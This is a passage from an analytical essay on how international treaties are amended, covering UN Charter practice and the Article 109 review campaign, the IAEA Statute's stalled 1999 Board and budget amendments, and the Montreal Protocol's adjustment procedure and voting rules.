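The hardest case, an amendment that would take a power away from a permanent member, is untested. The Assembly has never adopted one, so no permanent member has had to choose between ratifying it and visibly blocking it. Governments that expect a refusal have little reason to spend years gathering 129 votes. According to Ryan, talks on reforming the Security Council have continued since 2009 without producing an agreed package.

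### Changes that left the text alone

States have also changed how the Charter works without amending it. The best-known case concerns abstention. Article 27 requires "the concurring votes of the permanent members" for decisions of substance. Read literally, this wording means that a proposal fails if a permanent member abstains, but the Security Council has treated such proposals as adopted since its early years.

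Al-Jamali complained about this in 1955. One permanent member had abstained when the Council voted on admitting Israel, and Iraq did not accept that an abstention was a concurring vote. He wanted a review conference to define when an abstention counted as a veto.

The International Court of Justice dealt with the question instead, in its advisory opinion on Namibia of June 1971. South Africa, which was occupying Namibia, argued that the Council's request for the opinion was invalid because two permanent members had abstained from the vote. The Court replied that Council members, especially the permanent ones, had long and consistently treated a voluntary abstention as no bar to adopting a resolution. UN members had generally accepted this practice, and it had continued after states amended Article 27 in 1965 to raise the number of votes required, leaving the phrase about concurring votes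 unchanged.

The new reading suited the permanent members because they could let a decision through without endorsing it and could still veto one they opposed.

Two of the five permanent seats have changed hands in a similar way. In October 1971 the Assembly voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to recognise the representatives of the People's Republic as the only lawful representatives of China. The delegation from Taipei lost its place in the Assembly and on the Council. In December 1991, as the Soviet Union dissolved, Boris Yeltsin informed the Secretary-General that Russia, with the support of other former Soviet republics, would continue the Soviet Union's membership, including its permanent seat. Russia took the seat without a vote. Article 23 still lists the Republic of China and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics as permanent members.

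Both cases were about who was entitled to an existing permanent seat. The Assembly could treat China's case as a question of who represented the country, and other members chose to accept Russia as the continuation of the Soviet Union. Neither method could have given India or Brazil a permanent seat, because neither country had a claim to an existing one.

The "enemy state" clauses show that even text governments agree is obsolete can be hard to remove. Articles 53, 77 and 107 contain special rules for states that fought against the Charter's signatories in the Second World War, including exceptions to the ordinary limits on the use of force. Some governments wanted the clauses removed as early as the debates of 1955. In 1995 the Assembly recognised that they were obsolete and declared its intention to start amending the Charter at the earliest suitable session. World leaders resolved in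 2005 to delete them, but they remain in the Charter. Governments have little reason to spend effort on 129 ratifications to remove clauses they agree no longer matter, but until they do, any government can quote them.

Practice is most useful where the text is vague and nobody with the power to object does so. It could settle what "concurring" means, but it cannot increase the number of Security Council seats from fifteen to twenty-five, because the Charter states the number. It also cannot take the veto from a permanent member that insists on using it, since the abstention rule grew out of the permanent members' own conduct.

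Campaigns for voluntary restraint face the same limit. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that permanent members withhold their vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. The United Kingdom signed the pledge in September 2026, bringing the total to 128 states, one short of two-thirds of the membership, according to Gulf News' *UK joins call for limiting UN Security Council vetoes*. Reaching two-thirds would add political pressure, but the pledge would remain non-binding, so a permanent member that had signed it could still cast a veto.

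### The campaign of 2024 to 2026

The idea of a review conference returned to official statements in November 2024, when the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa jointly called for one under Article 109. The civil-society campaign group now called the Article 109 Coalition grew out of a meeting of activists in Kenya in May 2024, its spokesperson Sofía García told the Portuguese newspaper Diário de Notícias in July 2026. Its members, who include former diplomats and UN officials, formally founded it a year after the meeting. The Global Challenges Foundation, one of its funders, hosts the group's own account of its public launch, *Article 109 coalition launches at UNGA*.

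Most reports of growing support come from people who want the conference to happen. Justin Haner (2026), in *Momentum, Finally, to Change the UN Charter*, lists encouraging statements by governments but is an advocate's article. Together with Ryan, who also favours preparing for a conference, it gives this picture:

| Government | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil, India and South Africa | November 2024 | Called jointly for a review conference under Article 109 |
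| Kazakhstan | September 2025 | Called for a serious conversation about reviewing the Charter and endorsed Article 109 |
| The Gambia | September 2025 | Endorsed Article 109 |
| Romania | Mid-2026 | Called in the Assembly for states to invoke Article 109 |
| Kyrgyzstan | Mid-2026 | President told diplomats to prepare amendments |
| Japan | September 2026 | Prime minister told the Assembly that states should review the Charter |

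Six of these governments back the conference procedure itself, and calling a conference takes 129 governments. Haner also counts 148 states that called for UN reform at the Assembly in 2025, but a government can want reform and still prefer another route. The same caution applies to Partners for Multilateralism, an alliance that leaders from Brazil, India, Kenya, Canada, the European Union and elsewhere launched in September 2026. They promised to support UN reform and called several of the Charter's existing principles "not negotiable" in a launch article that The Brussels Times' *Global summit with EU unveils new alliance for reforming UN* (2026) summarises.

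Former leaders have gone further than most serving ones. The Club de Madrid, whose members are former presidents and prime ministers with no vote in the Assembly, called in June 2026 for a review conference to "rebalance power", according to the Article 109 Coalition's *Former world leaders call for invoking Article 109 in Madrid* (2026).

When the Assembly's 81st session opened on 8 September 2026, António Guterres, the outgoing Secretary-General, pointed delegates to a different programme, his UN80 Initiative. Arab News' *As new session opens at UN, outgoing and incoming leaders warn* describes it as a drive to overhaul overlapping structures and outdated mandates.

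Kyrgyzstan came closest to making a formal proposal. Haner reported in July that President Sadyr Japarov had promised to table amendments in September. That month, Japarov presented the Assembly with a plan with two permanent Council seats for Africa and one for Latin America. According to Interfax's *Президент Киргизии предложил реформировать ООН*, he said his government would formally submit its proposals from 1 January 2027, once it had joined the Security Council.

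The new permanent seats in his plan would require an amendment, but some of his other proposals would not. Anews' *Kyrgyz president calls for UN decisions to be treated as binding* (2026) reports that he proposed a public register of how far states carry out UN decisions, and asked the permanent members to refrain voluntarily from vetoes in cases of persistent non-compliance. The Assembly could set up the register by resolution, and voluntary restraint needs only the consent of the governments concerned.

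News coverage of the session up to November describes speeches in favour of reviewing the Charter but no draft resolution to call a conference. That month, Ryan was still urging governments to begin the diplomatic groundwork. The Coalition does not want a conference immediately. García told Diário de Notícias that tension between states was at a peak and that 2026 and 2027 were for preparation, a position close to the British formula of 1955, "at an appropriate time".

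### What a conference could do without the permanent members

Sceptics reply that a conference can only recommend changes, so any permanent member could negotiate for years and then refuse to ratify the result. Ryan accepts this and says that some advocates give the ratification rule too little attention. But he argues that amendments made by the ordinary route under Article 108 face the same veto, one at a time.

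His reply shows that a conference is no worse than the ordinary route at the last stage, but not that it is better. One possible advantage is that a conference could combine many changes in one package. A permanent member that would reject a limit on its veto might accept it alongside something it wanted. But one unacceptable clause can also cause the whole package to fail. In 1963, states agreed to enlarge two councils without holding a conference, and they left the veto unchanged.

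Ryan bases his case on results that need no ratification. A conference could adopt declarations or agree on how to read existing articles. It might, for example, reaffirm that a state that is party to a dispute must abstain from certain Council votes, a rule the Council seldom applies. American officials had a similar hope in 1955, when they wrote of procedural agreements outside the amendment process.

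The Assembly can already do most of this at an ordinary session. In 2022, for example, it decided to hold a debate within ten working days whenever a permanent member casts a veto. A review conference would add a meeting where every government states its position on the Charter as a whole, and the permanent members could not prevent it. Even if it produced no amendment, the conference might matter to the more than 140 current members that did not take part in founding the UN.

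Governments worry more about losing what the Charter already contains. García said that 99% of the diplomats and politicians she speaks to raise the danger of regressive amendments. Heba Aly, the Coalition's director, responds with voting data in CIVICUS's *A new world order is going to emerge* (2026). By the group's own analysis, attempts in the Assembly to roll back norms on climate change, gender and human rights have failed to win a two-thirds majority. The ratification rule adds a second barrier, so a harmful amendment looks unlikely, but the same barriers also make it harder to pass the changes Aly wants. Ryan adds that high thresholds for amendments would not by themselves stop a conference from adopting a regressive declaration.

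The Coalition plans to use political pressure to deal with the final veto. García hopes that voters will sway the governments of France and the United Kingdom, and that other permanent members will fear being left out. She concedes that a single permanent member could block a new text. In that case, she says, states might return to the starting point, or the majority might continue as "193 minus one".

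The Charter has no procedure for that. States could write a new treaty and either leave the UN or belong to both organisations, but the new treaty would not be an amendment under Article 108 or 109. They would need to persuade enough governments to join, and a new security council that excluded the United States, China or Russia would have to act against threats from the excluded state.

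## The IAEA Statute: amendment by two-thirds, from 1956 to 2026

The IAEA promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy in medicine, farming and power generation. Its inspectors check that states do not use the nuclear material and equipment under its supervision for military purposes.

States agreed on the Agency's Statute eleven years after the UN Charter. According to *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), 82 states attended the conference that settled the text, and 70 signed it on 26 October 1956. The signatories accepted an amendment rule that gives no state a veto.

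The leading nuclear powers had a special role in bringing the Statute into force. It needed ratification by 18 states, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. Any two of the five could therefore stay out without stopping the others. That role ended when the Statute came into force on 29 July 1957.

### Article XVIII step by step

Article XVIII of the Statute lets any member propose an amendment. The Director General, who heads the Agency's staff, must send certified copies of the proposal to all members at least ninety days before the General Conference considers it. The Conference meets once a year, and every member has a seat. The Board of Governors, which now has 35 members, submits observations on the proposal. The Conference must consider these observations but need not follow them.

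The amendment needs approval from two-thirds of the members present and voting at the Conference. If 120 of today's 181 members vote, 80 are enough. If the Statute required two-thirds of all members, as the UN Charter does, the amendment would need 121.

At the acceptance stage, two-thirds of all members must deposit an acceptance with the United States government, which keeps the Statute's records. With 181 members, any 121 are enough. A member that has lost its vote over two years of unpaid dues still counts towards the total. When the 121st acceptance arrives, the amendment comes into force for all members, including up to 60 that have not accepted it.

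A member unwilling to accept an amendment may withdraw by written notice. The IAEA's drafters wrote this right into the Statute, whereas the UN's left it to a declaration. The Statute also lets any member leave for any reason once it has been in force for five years, so the separate right to withdraw over an amendment has added nothing since July 1962. A state that leaves must still pay its dues for the year and honour its contracts for Agency projects.

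### The general review and three amendments

The drafters also provided for a general review of the Statute, and avoided two weaknesses of the UN's version. The Statute itself put the question on the agenda of the fifth annual session, where a simple majority of those voting could approve a review. The review would take place at the next year's Conference, so nobody had to negotiate a date. The low threshold also did not lapse, so any later session may approve a review in the same way.

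The fifth session met in 1961, but the Statute has never had a general revision. The session approved a narrow amendment to Article VI, on the Board's membership, and states have since brought two more amendments to that article into force. All three were made under the ordinary procedure, according to an official edition of the Statute kept online by UN-Oceans, a UN coordinating group on ocean affairs. The fixed date and low threshold made it easy to call a review but didn't give governments a reason to want one.

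| Approved by the Conference | In force | Change to the Board | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 31 January 1963 | Enlarged from 23 to 25 members | About 16 months |
| 1970 | 1 June 1973 | Enlarged from 25 to 34 members | About 32 months |
| 1984 | 28 December 1989 | Enlarged from 34 to 35 members | About 63 months |

The wait roughly doubled each time, even though the last of these amendments added only one seat. None of them changed the Agency's inspections, which states have strengthened through separate agreements.

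### The amendments of October 1999

On 1 October 1999 the General Conference approved two more amendments, but neither has come into force. One would replace annual budgets with two-year budgets, and the other would enlarge the Board from 35 members to 43. The outgoing Board would choose 18 of them from the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and the Conference would elect the other 25.

By then members had been arguing about Article VI for more than twenty years. The Board's report on the last round of talks, the IAEA's *Amendment of Article VI of the Statute* (1999), includes letters from several of the parties. Some delegations saw no need for a larger Board and would accept at most six extra seats. The African Group and the Arab ambassadors wanted at least seven, and the group for the Middle East and South Asia wanted eight.

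The distribution of seats caused as much trouble as their number. In the Board's last discussions, Eastern Europe and Latin America both claimed a one-third share in a single seat. Morocco's governor called this the main difficulty. According to the IAEA record of the meeting, Argentina's governor disagreed and said nearly all the groups had legitimate claims, because the Statute's list of areas dated from a world that no longer existed.

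The Board could not agree on a size to recommend and reported this to the Conference. Within a week the Conference settled on eight extra seats. It also endorsed a statement by its president that Latin America and Eastern Europe would take turns in one of them, with Latin America first. The ninety-day rule did not prevent this late bargaining, because the Director General had already circulated a text for the Conference to modify.

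The hardest dispute was over which states belonged to which area. The Statute divides the Board's seats among eight areas of the world but, as Kazakhstan pointed out in a paper for the IAEA Conference of 2024, it has no procedure for assigning states to them. Informal regional groups put forward the candidates instead, and 17 members belonged to no group by 2023. Kazakhstan had been trying to join one since 2009. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Achieves a Significant Diplomatic Breakthrough in the IAEA*, a state outside the groups could not compete on equal terms for a seat on the Board and had no part in the regional consultations that shape the Agency's main decisions.

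A 1997 Canadian proposal attached a list that placed each member in an area. Japan's 1998 proposal postponed the list. Two-thirds of the Board and two-thirds of the Conference would have to agree on it, and nobody could later move a state to another area without its consent. In 1999 the Board's chairman, Miroslav Gregoric of Slovenia, suggested raising both majorities to 90% and dropping the consent requirement.

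The Conference adopted a version of his idea in the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (1999). The new Board cannot form until 90% of those voting in the old Board, and 90% of those voting in the Conference, approve a list that assigns every member to an area. Later changes to the list need the same majorities and consensus within any area they affect.

Gregoric calculated that about four votes in the Board or ten in the Conference could block the list. If all 181 members voted today, 19 could block it. This condition is far stricter than Article XVIII and applies in addition to the 121 acceptances. In a flyer urging states to accept the amendment, the IAEA calls their acceptance only "a first step".

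The letters suggest who might use such a blocking minority. Israel preferred Japan's original wording, under which nobody could move a state without its consent, but accepted the 90% rule as a compromise. Iraq wanted the members of each area to agree unanimously on that area's initial membership. Syria objected that a 90% majority had no precedent in international bodies and wanted each group to have the main say over who belonged to it. The dispute was probably in large part about whether Israel would sit with its neighbours, although nobody put it that way in these letters.

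The Conference does not seem any closer to agreeing on a list. In September 2026 it failed to adopt any of its five customary resolutions, according to Russia's mission in Vienna, quoted by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti. This is one delegation's account, and the resolutions concerned other subjects, but it suggests that the Conference is unlikely to reach 90% on the membership of regional groups.

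### A target that moves

By 12 June 2025, 68 states had accepted the Board amendment, according to the Director General's report in the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, bringing the total to 70.

The number required has been rising too, because the Statute requires two-thirds of the current members, not two-thirds of the members in 1999. It was 114 in IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2019) and 116 in IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2021). In September 2026 the Conference approved the admission of Timor-Leste, which RIA Novosti counted as the 182nd member. China's CCTV News noted that Timor-Leste must still deposit its acceptance of the Statute. When it does, the number required will rise from 121 to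 122.

| Date | Acceptances needed | Acceptances received | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | 114 | 62 | 52 |
| June 2021 | 116 | 62 | 54 |
| June 2025 | 120 | 68 | 52 |
| September 2026 | 121 | 70 | 51 |
| After Timor-Leste joins | 122 | 70 | 52 |

In the six years to June 2025, six states accepted the amendment, but the number of acceptances required also rose by six, so the amendment came no closer to entering into force. If both numbers keep rising by one a year, the gap will stay the same until there are no states left for the Agency to admit.

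The number of acceptances required will stop rising once the Agency has no more states to admit. About 195 states could plausibly belong, and two-thirds of 195 is 130. At a given pace, the wait will therefore be at least the time needed to collect the 51 acceptances now missing, and at most the time needed to collect 60.

| Pace | Acceptances per year | Years left if the target stays at 121 | Years left if it rises to 130 |
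|---|---|---|---|
| October 1999 to December 2004 | 7.8 | 7 | 8 |
| 2005 to 2014 | 1.9 | 27 | 32 |
| July 2019 to June 2025 | 1.0 | 51 | 60 |
| Whole period, 1999 to 2026 | 2.6 | 20 | 23 |

The average for the whole period overstates the recent pace of acceptance, because 41 of the 70 acceptances came in about the first five years. Only two states accepted the amendment between 2015 and 2019. At the pace of 2019 to 2025, the amendment would have enough acceptances between 2077 and 2086, and the Board and Conference would still have to agree on the list.

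### Why governments have not accepted

The condition about regional groups can explain only part of the delay. A government has little reason to take an amendment through parliament if it expects a few states to block the list afterwards. But the budget amendment, which passed on the same day and needs the same number of acceptances, has no such condition and has received fewer acceptances. IAEA's *Amendment to Article XIV.A of the Statute* (2005) listed 38, and its *Amendement de l’article XIV.A du Statut* (2025) listed 62. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute* still listed 62 in June 2026.

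The Agency already meets some of the need for the budget amendment by preparing its programme and budget for two years at a time. IAEA's *General Conference Documents* lists one for 2026 and 2027. Members therefore get much of the benefit of longer planning without ratifying the amendment. They still have to adopt a budget every year, which the Director General told them in 2025 takes up considerable resources. The amendment would save some of that work, but a minister would find it hard to interest a parliament in the saving.

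The same explanation works less well for the Board, because the Statute fixes the Board's size and practice cannot add eight seats. Informal groups can still choose candidates and admit states that used to belong to no group. Between 2023 and a later meeting of the Board, the number of members outside the groups fell from 17 to 12, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *IAEA Board of Governors Supports Kazakhstan’s Efforts*.

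Disputes over seats and groups have clearly influenced some governments. Six states (Australia, Ecuador, Iran, Kenya, Seychelles and Syria) have accepted the budget amendment but not the Board amendment, so each has shown that it can complete the procedure for amending the Statute. Syria also told Gregoric in 1999 that it could not accept the 90% rule, so its failure to accept the Board amendment, at least, looks deliberate.

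Another 14 states have accepted only the Board amendment. Ten of them are in Africa or Latin America, two of the regions that pressed for seats in 1999, which suggests that the prospect of a seat persuades some governments to accept.

But most of the states expected to gain from the amendment have not accepted it. Africa would have five of the elected seats, more than any other area, and the eight extra seats are one more than the African Group demanded, yet only ten African states have accepted. Egypt's ambassador wrote to Gregoric for the African Group, Kuwait's for the Arab ambassadors, India's for the Middle East and South Asia, and Cuba's for Latin America and the Caribbean. None of those four countries has accepted. If governments were deciding mainly by what they would gain or lose, many more of the states that stand to gain would have accepted by now.

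Low priority better explains the dates of acceptance. Fifty-six states have accepted both amendments, and for at least 51 of them the two acceptances have the same date. Their governments seem to have handled both amendments together when they got to the Statute. A government that disliked or was unsure about one amendment would have had reason to handle them separately.

The Conference has not given the subject much time either. The IAEA's *Committee of the Whole Record of the Fourth Meeting* (2023) lists in its contents three paragraphs of discussion on the Article VI amendment, compared with 36 on equality among members and 79 on nuclear safety. Every two years the Director General reports on progress, and the Conference again encourages members to accept the amendment "as soon as possible".

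In these records, no government has explained its inaction, so this remains an inference, but recent events support it. In September 2023 the Conference adopted a resolution from Kazakhstan on equality among members, with 56 co-sponsors. The resolution also urged states to ratify the Board amendment, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan is pursuing sovereign equality of Member States in the IAEA*. The next year some members held an event to promote it, and the Agency's lawyers have been offering to help governments with the legislation.

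Six states accepted the Board amendment in the two and a half years after the resolution, compared with two in the four years before it. Only one of the six, Namibia, also accepted the budget amendment, which had no comparable campaign. The numbers are small and other causes are possible, but the pattern suggests that many governments have no objection to the Board amendment and will accept it if somebody keeps asking.

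### Stalling without a veto

Under Article XVIII, failing to act on an amendment has the same effect as refusing it. The IAEA has 181 members, so 61 can keep an amendment out of force by doing nothing. The Board amendment still lacks acceptances from 111, including the United States, Russia, China and India. The first three could each block it alone under the UN Charter's rule, but under the Statute their acceptances carry no extra weight, and the other members could bring the amendment into force without them.

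That removes one way to fail, but it also spreads the responsibility. In the 1960s, supporters of a larger Security Council knew which five governments to press, while supporters of the IAEA amendment have to persuade any 51 of 111. None of these governments has much reason to think the outcome depends on it, so even a state that favours the change can wait for the others.

When an organization has many members, a small change in how likely each is to accept an amendment can decide whether it succeeds. Suppose each of the IAEA's 181 members independently accepts an amendment with the same probability, *p*. The expected number of acceptances is 181*p*, with a standard deviation of about 6 when *p* is near two-thirds. The chance of reaching the required 121 acceptances is about 3.5% if *p* is 60%, about 84% if *p* is 70%, and above 99% if *p* is 75%. Real governments influence one another,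 so the change from failure to success would be less abrupt than this. But only 39% of members have accepted the Board amendment after 26 years, so a modest increase in effort would not be enough to bring it into force.

The earlier estimates for a charter with nine members assumed that every government acts on its judgement of a proposal. But the record since 1999 shows that a government can judge an amendment correctly, vote for it at the Conference and still never send in its acceptance.

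The Statute sets no deadline for acceptance, so the 1999 amendments can still come into force decades from now. The oldest acceptance, from Malta in December 1999, still counts. If the Board amendment succeeds late in the century, it will bring in a distribution of seats that diplomats negotiated in 1999, based on a list of areas that Argentina's governor already considered out of date. Members could draft a better text, but they would lose the 70 acceptances they have collected, which is a reason to keep the old one.

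## The Montreal Protocol's adjustments: binding changes without ratification

The IAEA's 1999 amendments remain out of force because most governments have never formally accepted them. The parties to the Montreal Protocol avoid this problem for one kind of change, called an adjustment, which binds every party without formal acceptance. They have adopted seven rounds of adjustments since 1990, and each came into force within a year.

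### What the 1987 Protocol controlled

The original Protocol covered chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. Both rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people, crops and sea life from ultraviolet radiation.

Each party had to limit both its production and its consumption of the chemicals. The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. For CFCs, the limit was at first the party's 1986 level, then 80% of that level from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. For halons, the Protocol required only a freeze. Developing countries that used little of either could wait ten years before complying.

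The drafters knew that these numbers might soon look wrong. Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina had warned in 1974 that CFCs were harming the ozone layer, and British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. But when negotiators met in Montreal in September 1987, researchers had not yet established what caused the hole, and industry had no obvious substitutes for many uses. The preamble therefore named the elimination of ozone-depleting emissions as the ultimate objective, "on the basis of developments in scientific knowledge", while the controls required only a 50 percent cut. The parties would need a way to go further without negotiating a new treaty each time.

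The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) also made it hard to back out of the planned 50% cut. The cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the parties voting decided otherwise, and those parties had to account for at least two-thirds of total consumption. Tightening the controls required the same two-thirds vote, but the parties in favor had to account for only half of total consumption.

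### Article 2(9) step by step

The *Handbook for the Montreal Protocol* (1993), published by the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the Protocol, contains the adjustment procedure with its early changes. Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information from expert panels. Under Article 2(9), the parties may then make adjustments "based on the assessments".

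The parties may adjust a chemical's ozone-depleting potential, a rating of how much ozone a given weight of it destroys. In 1995, for example, they lowered the rating of methyl bromide, a pesticide, from 0.7 to 0.6. They may also adjust the schedule, which sets how much of a listed chemical each party may produce or consume, and from what date. Legally, these adjustments are only loosely tied to the assessments, because the panels need not recommend a change and nobody is assigned to check that a decision follows from the evidence.

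The Secretariat must send any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, they may adopt the adjustment "as a last resort" by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. That majority must also meet a second condition, which the parties rewrote in 1990.

The UN Secretary-General, as depositary, then notifies the parties. The adjustment comes into force six months after the date of that notice, unless the decision sets another date. In the 1995 round, the parties adopted the changes on 7 December, the Secretary-General sent the notice on 5 February 1996, and most of the changes took effect on 5 August. Because proposals also require six months' notice before the meeting, a change takes at least a year from proposal to legal force.

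A decision to adjust the Protocol is "binding on all Parties", including those that voted against it or stayed away. This was a deliberate choice, because the Protocol lets parties opt out of some other decisions. For example, a party that objects to a list of products containing CFCs does not have to ban imports of those products from states outside the Protocol. A government that cannot accept an adjustment can only withdraw from the whole Protocol.

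States still consent to adjustments, but they do so in advance. By ratifying the Protocol, a state accepts the adjustment procedure and therefore any limits it later sets for the chemicals on the list. The state's parliament votes only once, before those limits are known.

A copy of the 1997 adjustments, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997), seems inconsistent with this rule. It is headed "not in force for the United States", without explanation. Article 2(9) allows no such exception, and the depositary's notice in the same document contains none. The heading may reflect a question of American domestic law, which is separate from whether the adjustments bind the United States towards other parties.

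### From consumption to a double majority

Under the 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority had to represent at least 50% of the parties' total consumption of the controlled substances. The largest users could therefore block a change together, however few they were. The total included parties absent from the meeting, so a large user could also help block a change by staying away.

The London Amendment of 1990 removed the consumption test. As the Ozone Secretariat's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) sets out, the two-thirds majority must now include a majority of the developing countries present and voting, and a majority of the other parties present and voting. ("Developing countries" here means those entitled to the ten-year delay.)

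Suppose 90 parties attend a meeting and all vote. Fifty are developing countries that together consume 150 units of CFCs a year, and the other 40 are richer countries that together consume 850. All 40 richer countries and 20 of the developing countries vote for an earlier phase-out, and the other 30 developing countries vote against it.

The proposal has 60 votes out of 90, exactly two-thirds, and its supporters account for at least 850 of the 1,000 units. It passes under the 1987 rule and binds all 30 opponents, but it fails under the 1990 rule because only 20 of the 50 developing countries support it.

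Suppose instead that three rich countries, which together consume 550 units, oppose the proposal and the other 87 parties support it. The supporters consume only 450 units, so the proposal fails under the 1987 rule. It passes easily under the 1990 rule, because all 50 developing countries and 37 of the 40 others are in favour.

| Who wants to block | Votes needed under the 1987 rule | Votes needed under the 1990 rule |
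|---|---|---|
| Developing countries | 31 | 25 |
| The three largest consumers and other rich countries | 3 | 20 |

The change took power from a few large consumers and gave it to each group as a whole. More than a third of all the votes can block any proposal, so a group benefits from being able to block with half of its own votes only if it makes up less than two-thirds of the meeting. Developing countries make up roughly three-quarters of the Protocol's 198 parties. At a full meeting today, the double majority would give them no extra power to block, while about 25 richer states could stop an adjustment that everyone else supported.

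The old rule would also have worked less well over time, because weighting votes by the activity a treaty aims to end eventually gives the most influence to the last countries to stop. As rich countries stopped using CFCs, their share of total consumption would have fallen towards zero, and the power to block further cuts would have passed to the countries still using the chemicals.

The parties changed the voting rule by formal amendment, so the new rule applied at first only to those that ratified it. The amendment came into force on 10 August 1992, and 65 parties had ratified it by the end of July 1993. The rest ratified it gradually, and until they had, two voting rules were in principle in force at once. A meeting cannot count one vote under both rules, but the parties did not have to settle which one applied as long as they decided by consensus.

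### Seven rounds

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the latest of them in 2018.

| Meeting | In force | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | March 1991 | CFCs and halons to end by 2000, apart from essential uses of halons |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | September 1993 | End date moved to 1996 for CFCs and two industrial solvents, and to 1994 for halons |
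| Vienna, December 1995 | August 1996 | Methyl bromide to end in 2010 in richer countries; first limits on it, and on HCFCs, for developing countries |
| Montreal, September 1997 | June 1998 | Methyl bromide to end in 2005 in richer countries and 2015 in developing ones |
| Beijing, December 1999 | 2000 | Richer countries to phase out the production they were still allowed for developing countries' needs |
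| Montreal, September 2007 | 2008 | HCFCs to end ten years earlier in developing countries, with faster cuts in richer ones |
| Quito, November 2018 | June 2019 | Small remaining allowance for HCFCs extended to fire-protection equipment and a few special uses |

Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) replaced CFCs in many uses and do less damage to the ozone layer. The parties added HCFCs, methyl bromide and the two solvents to the Protocol by amendment, and then changed the schedules for these chemicals by adjustment.

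The London changes took a little over eight months from adoption to legal force, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The Copenhagen round took about ten months and the Quito round less than eight. The fastest amendment to the UN Charter took 20 months, and the IAEA Board amendment of 1999 is still not in force after 27 years.

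Adjustments can favour countries that need more time. *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) confirmed that the developing countries' ten-year delay for CFCs ran from the London schedule, not the stricter Copenhagen one, so their deadline was 2010 instead of 2006. The same round gave them until 2040 to stop consuming HCFCs, with a freeze from 2016.

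The Beijing round dealt with a side effect of that delay. Richer countries had to stop producing CFCs for themselves in 1996, but they could still make up to 15% of their 1986 level to supply developing countries. According to *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, which collects the texts of the later rounds, the parties replaced this allowance with a cap equal to each producer's average output for developing countries in 1995 to 1997. The cap would fall to 80% of that average in 2003, 50% in 2005, 15% in 2007 and zero in 2010. Halon production for developing countries would also end in 2010.

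In 2007 the parties returned to HCFCs, bringing the developing countries' freeze forward from 2016 to 2013 and their phase-out from 2040 to 2030. From then until 2040, those countries may use an average of 2.5% of their earlier level each year to service old cooling equipment. The parties reviewed this allowance in July 2025 and left it unchanged, which required no formal decision.

Five of the seven rounds fell in the first ten years. The pace probably slowed mainly because there was less left to adjust. By the end of 1999 the parties had set an end date for most of the chemicals then on the list, and once a chemical has an end date, they can do little more by adjustment than bring it forward or close an exemption. The parties have also used the procedure to loosen a limit slightly, in the Quito round.

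### CFCs from half to zero

The table uses CFCs to show how much the first two rounds of adjustments changed. It gives the annual limits under three successive schedules for a richer country that consumed 100 units in 1986, leaving out the exemptions for essential uses.

| Year | 1987 text | After London (1990) | After Copenhagen (1992) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80 | 100 | 25 |
| 1995 | 80 | 50 | 25 |
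| 1996 | 80 | 50 | 0 |
| 1997 | 80 | 15 | 0 |
| 1998 | 65 | 15 | 0 |
| 1999 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| Each year from 2000 to 2009 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, 1994 to 2009 | 935 | 245 | 50 |

(The figure of 65 for 1998 is an average, because the 1987 limit fell from 80 to 50 halfway through the year.)

The London round allowed more CFCs than the original text in 1994, because it dropped the early 20% cut, but far less from 1995. The Copenhagen round then cut the total by another four-fifths. Together, the two rounds reduced the CFCs the country could lawfully consume over these 16 years by about 95%. Both changes bound the country without any parliament having to ratify them.

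Businesses had little time to prepare once the Copenhagen adjustments came into force on 22 September 1993, because the cut to 25% applied from 1 January 1994. Anyone following the negotiations had known about the cut since November 1992. If the parties had needed to wait for ratifications, the cut would almost certainly not have become binding in time.

The parties softened the final step by reserving the power to permit production and consumption necessary for uses they agreed were essential. A country with no alternative to a controlled substance in a medical spray, for example, could ask for an exemption, so it had less reason to oppose a zero limit for everything else.

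### The vote nobody seems to have held

The parties appear never to have used the last-resort vote on an adjustment. The Ozone Secretariat's list describes all seven rounds as agreed, and the Secretariat's *Ozone Timeline* mentions no vote either. In a ceremonial speech in November 2025, Inger Andersen, the head of the UN Environment Programme, told the parties that the Protocol "has always found its way to consensus when it mattered most". The phrase "when it mattered most" leaves room for exceptions, but the parties' recent conduct supports her claim.

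At that meeting, the parties quarrelled over a vacant committee seat for Eastern Europe. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025), from a service that covers UN environmental talks, reports that Czechia nominated itself with the support of 24 other countries, and that Russia objected with the support of Kyrgyzstan. The delegates argued until after midnight, then agreed to hold an extra meeting the next year instead of voting on the nomination.

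By the time the parties met in Bangkok in July 2026, the region's governments had agreed on a different candidate, Azerbaijan, and Uzbekistan had withdrawn its nomination to make this possible. The parties elected Azerbaijan by acclamation, in a meeting that lasted 50 minutes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026). A committee seat matters less than a phase-out date, so states that waited eight months to avoid a vote on a seat are unlikely to have voted casually on the chemicals.

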